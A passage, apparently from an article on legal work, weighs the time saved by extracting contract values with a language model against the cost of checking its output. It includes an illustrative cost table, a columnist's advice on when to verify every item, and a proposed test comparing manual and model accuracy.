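A company that checks everything may save little or no time over doing the work by hand, depending on what the checks involve. Suppose it takes 40 minutes to read a contract in full and extract the 12 values by hand, or about 1,333 hours for all 2,000 contracts. The table gives invented but plausible figures for the same work with a model.

| Work | Hours |
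|---|---|
| Setting up and testing the system | 200 |
| Comparing the 12 quoted passages with each contract, 6 minutes per contract | 200 |
| Investigating 400 contracts that the automatic checks flag, 15 minutes each | 100 |
| Reading the 200 most valuable contracts in full, 40 minutes each | 133 |
| Auditing 50 contracts by hand, 40 minutes each | 33 |
| Total | 666 |

The company saves about half the time, and the automatic checks add almost no work for each extra contract. But staff read only a tenth of the contracts in full. For the other 1,800, someone has confirmed that each value matches its passage, but they may have missed an exception elsewhere in the contract. If the company can't accept that risk, someone has to read those contracts too, which takes another 1,200 hours and cancels out the time saved.

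The objection is much weaker for court filings, where looking up a case takes a few minutes and the lawyer has a duty to do it anyway. 정 suggests checking every item in documents that go to outsiders, support decisions or establish legal rights, but only a sample of items in documents for internal reference. In the same column, 정 warns that an approval step in which someone only presses a button can make a breach of duty easier to prove, because it leaves a record of a review that never took place.

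The comparison also has to account for errors in manual work. A person who reads 2,000 contracts in full will miss some exceptions and mistype some dates. To find out which method is more accurate, the company could have staff process 100 contracts by hand, run the same 100 through the model and its checks, and have a lawyer resolve every difference. The lawyer should also reread a few contracts where the two methods agree, since both may have missed the same clause.
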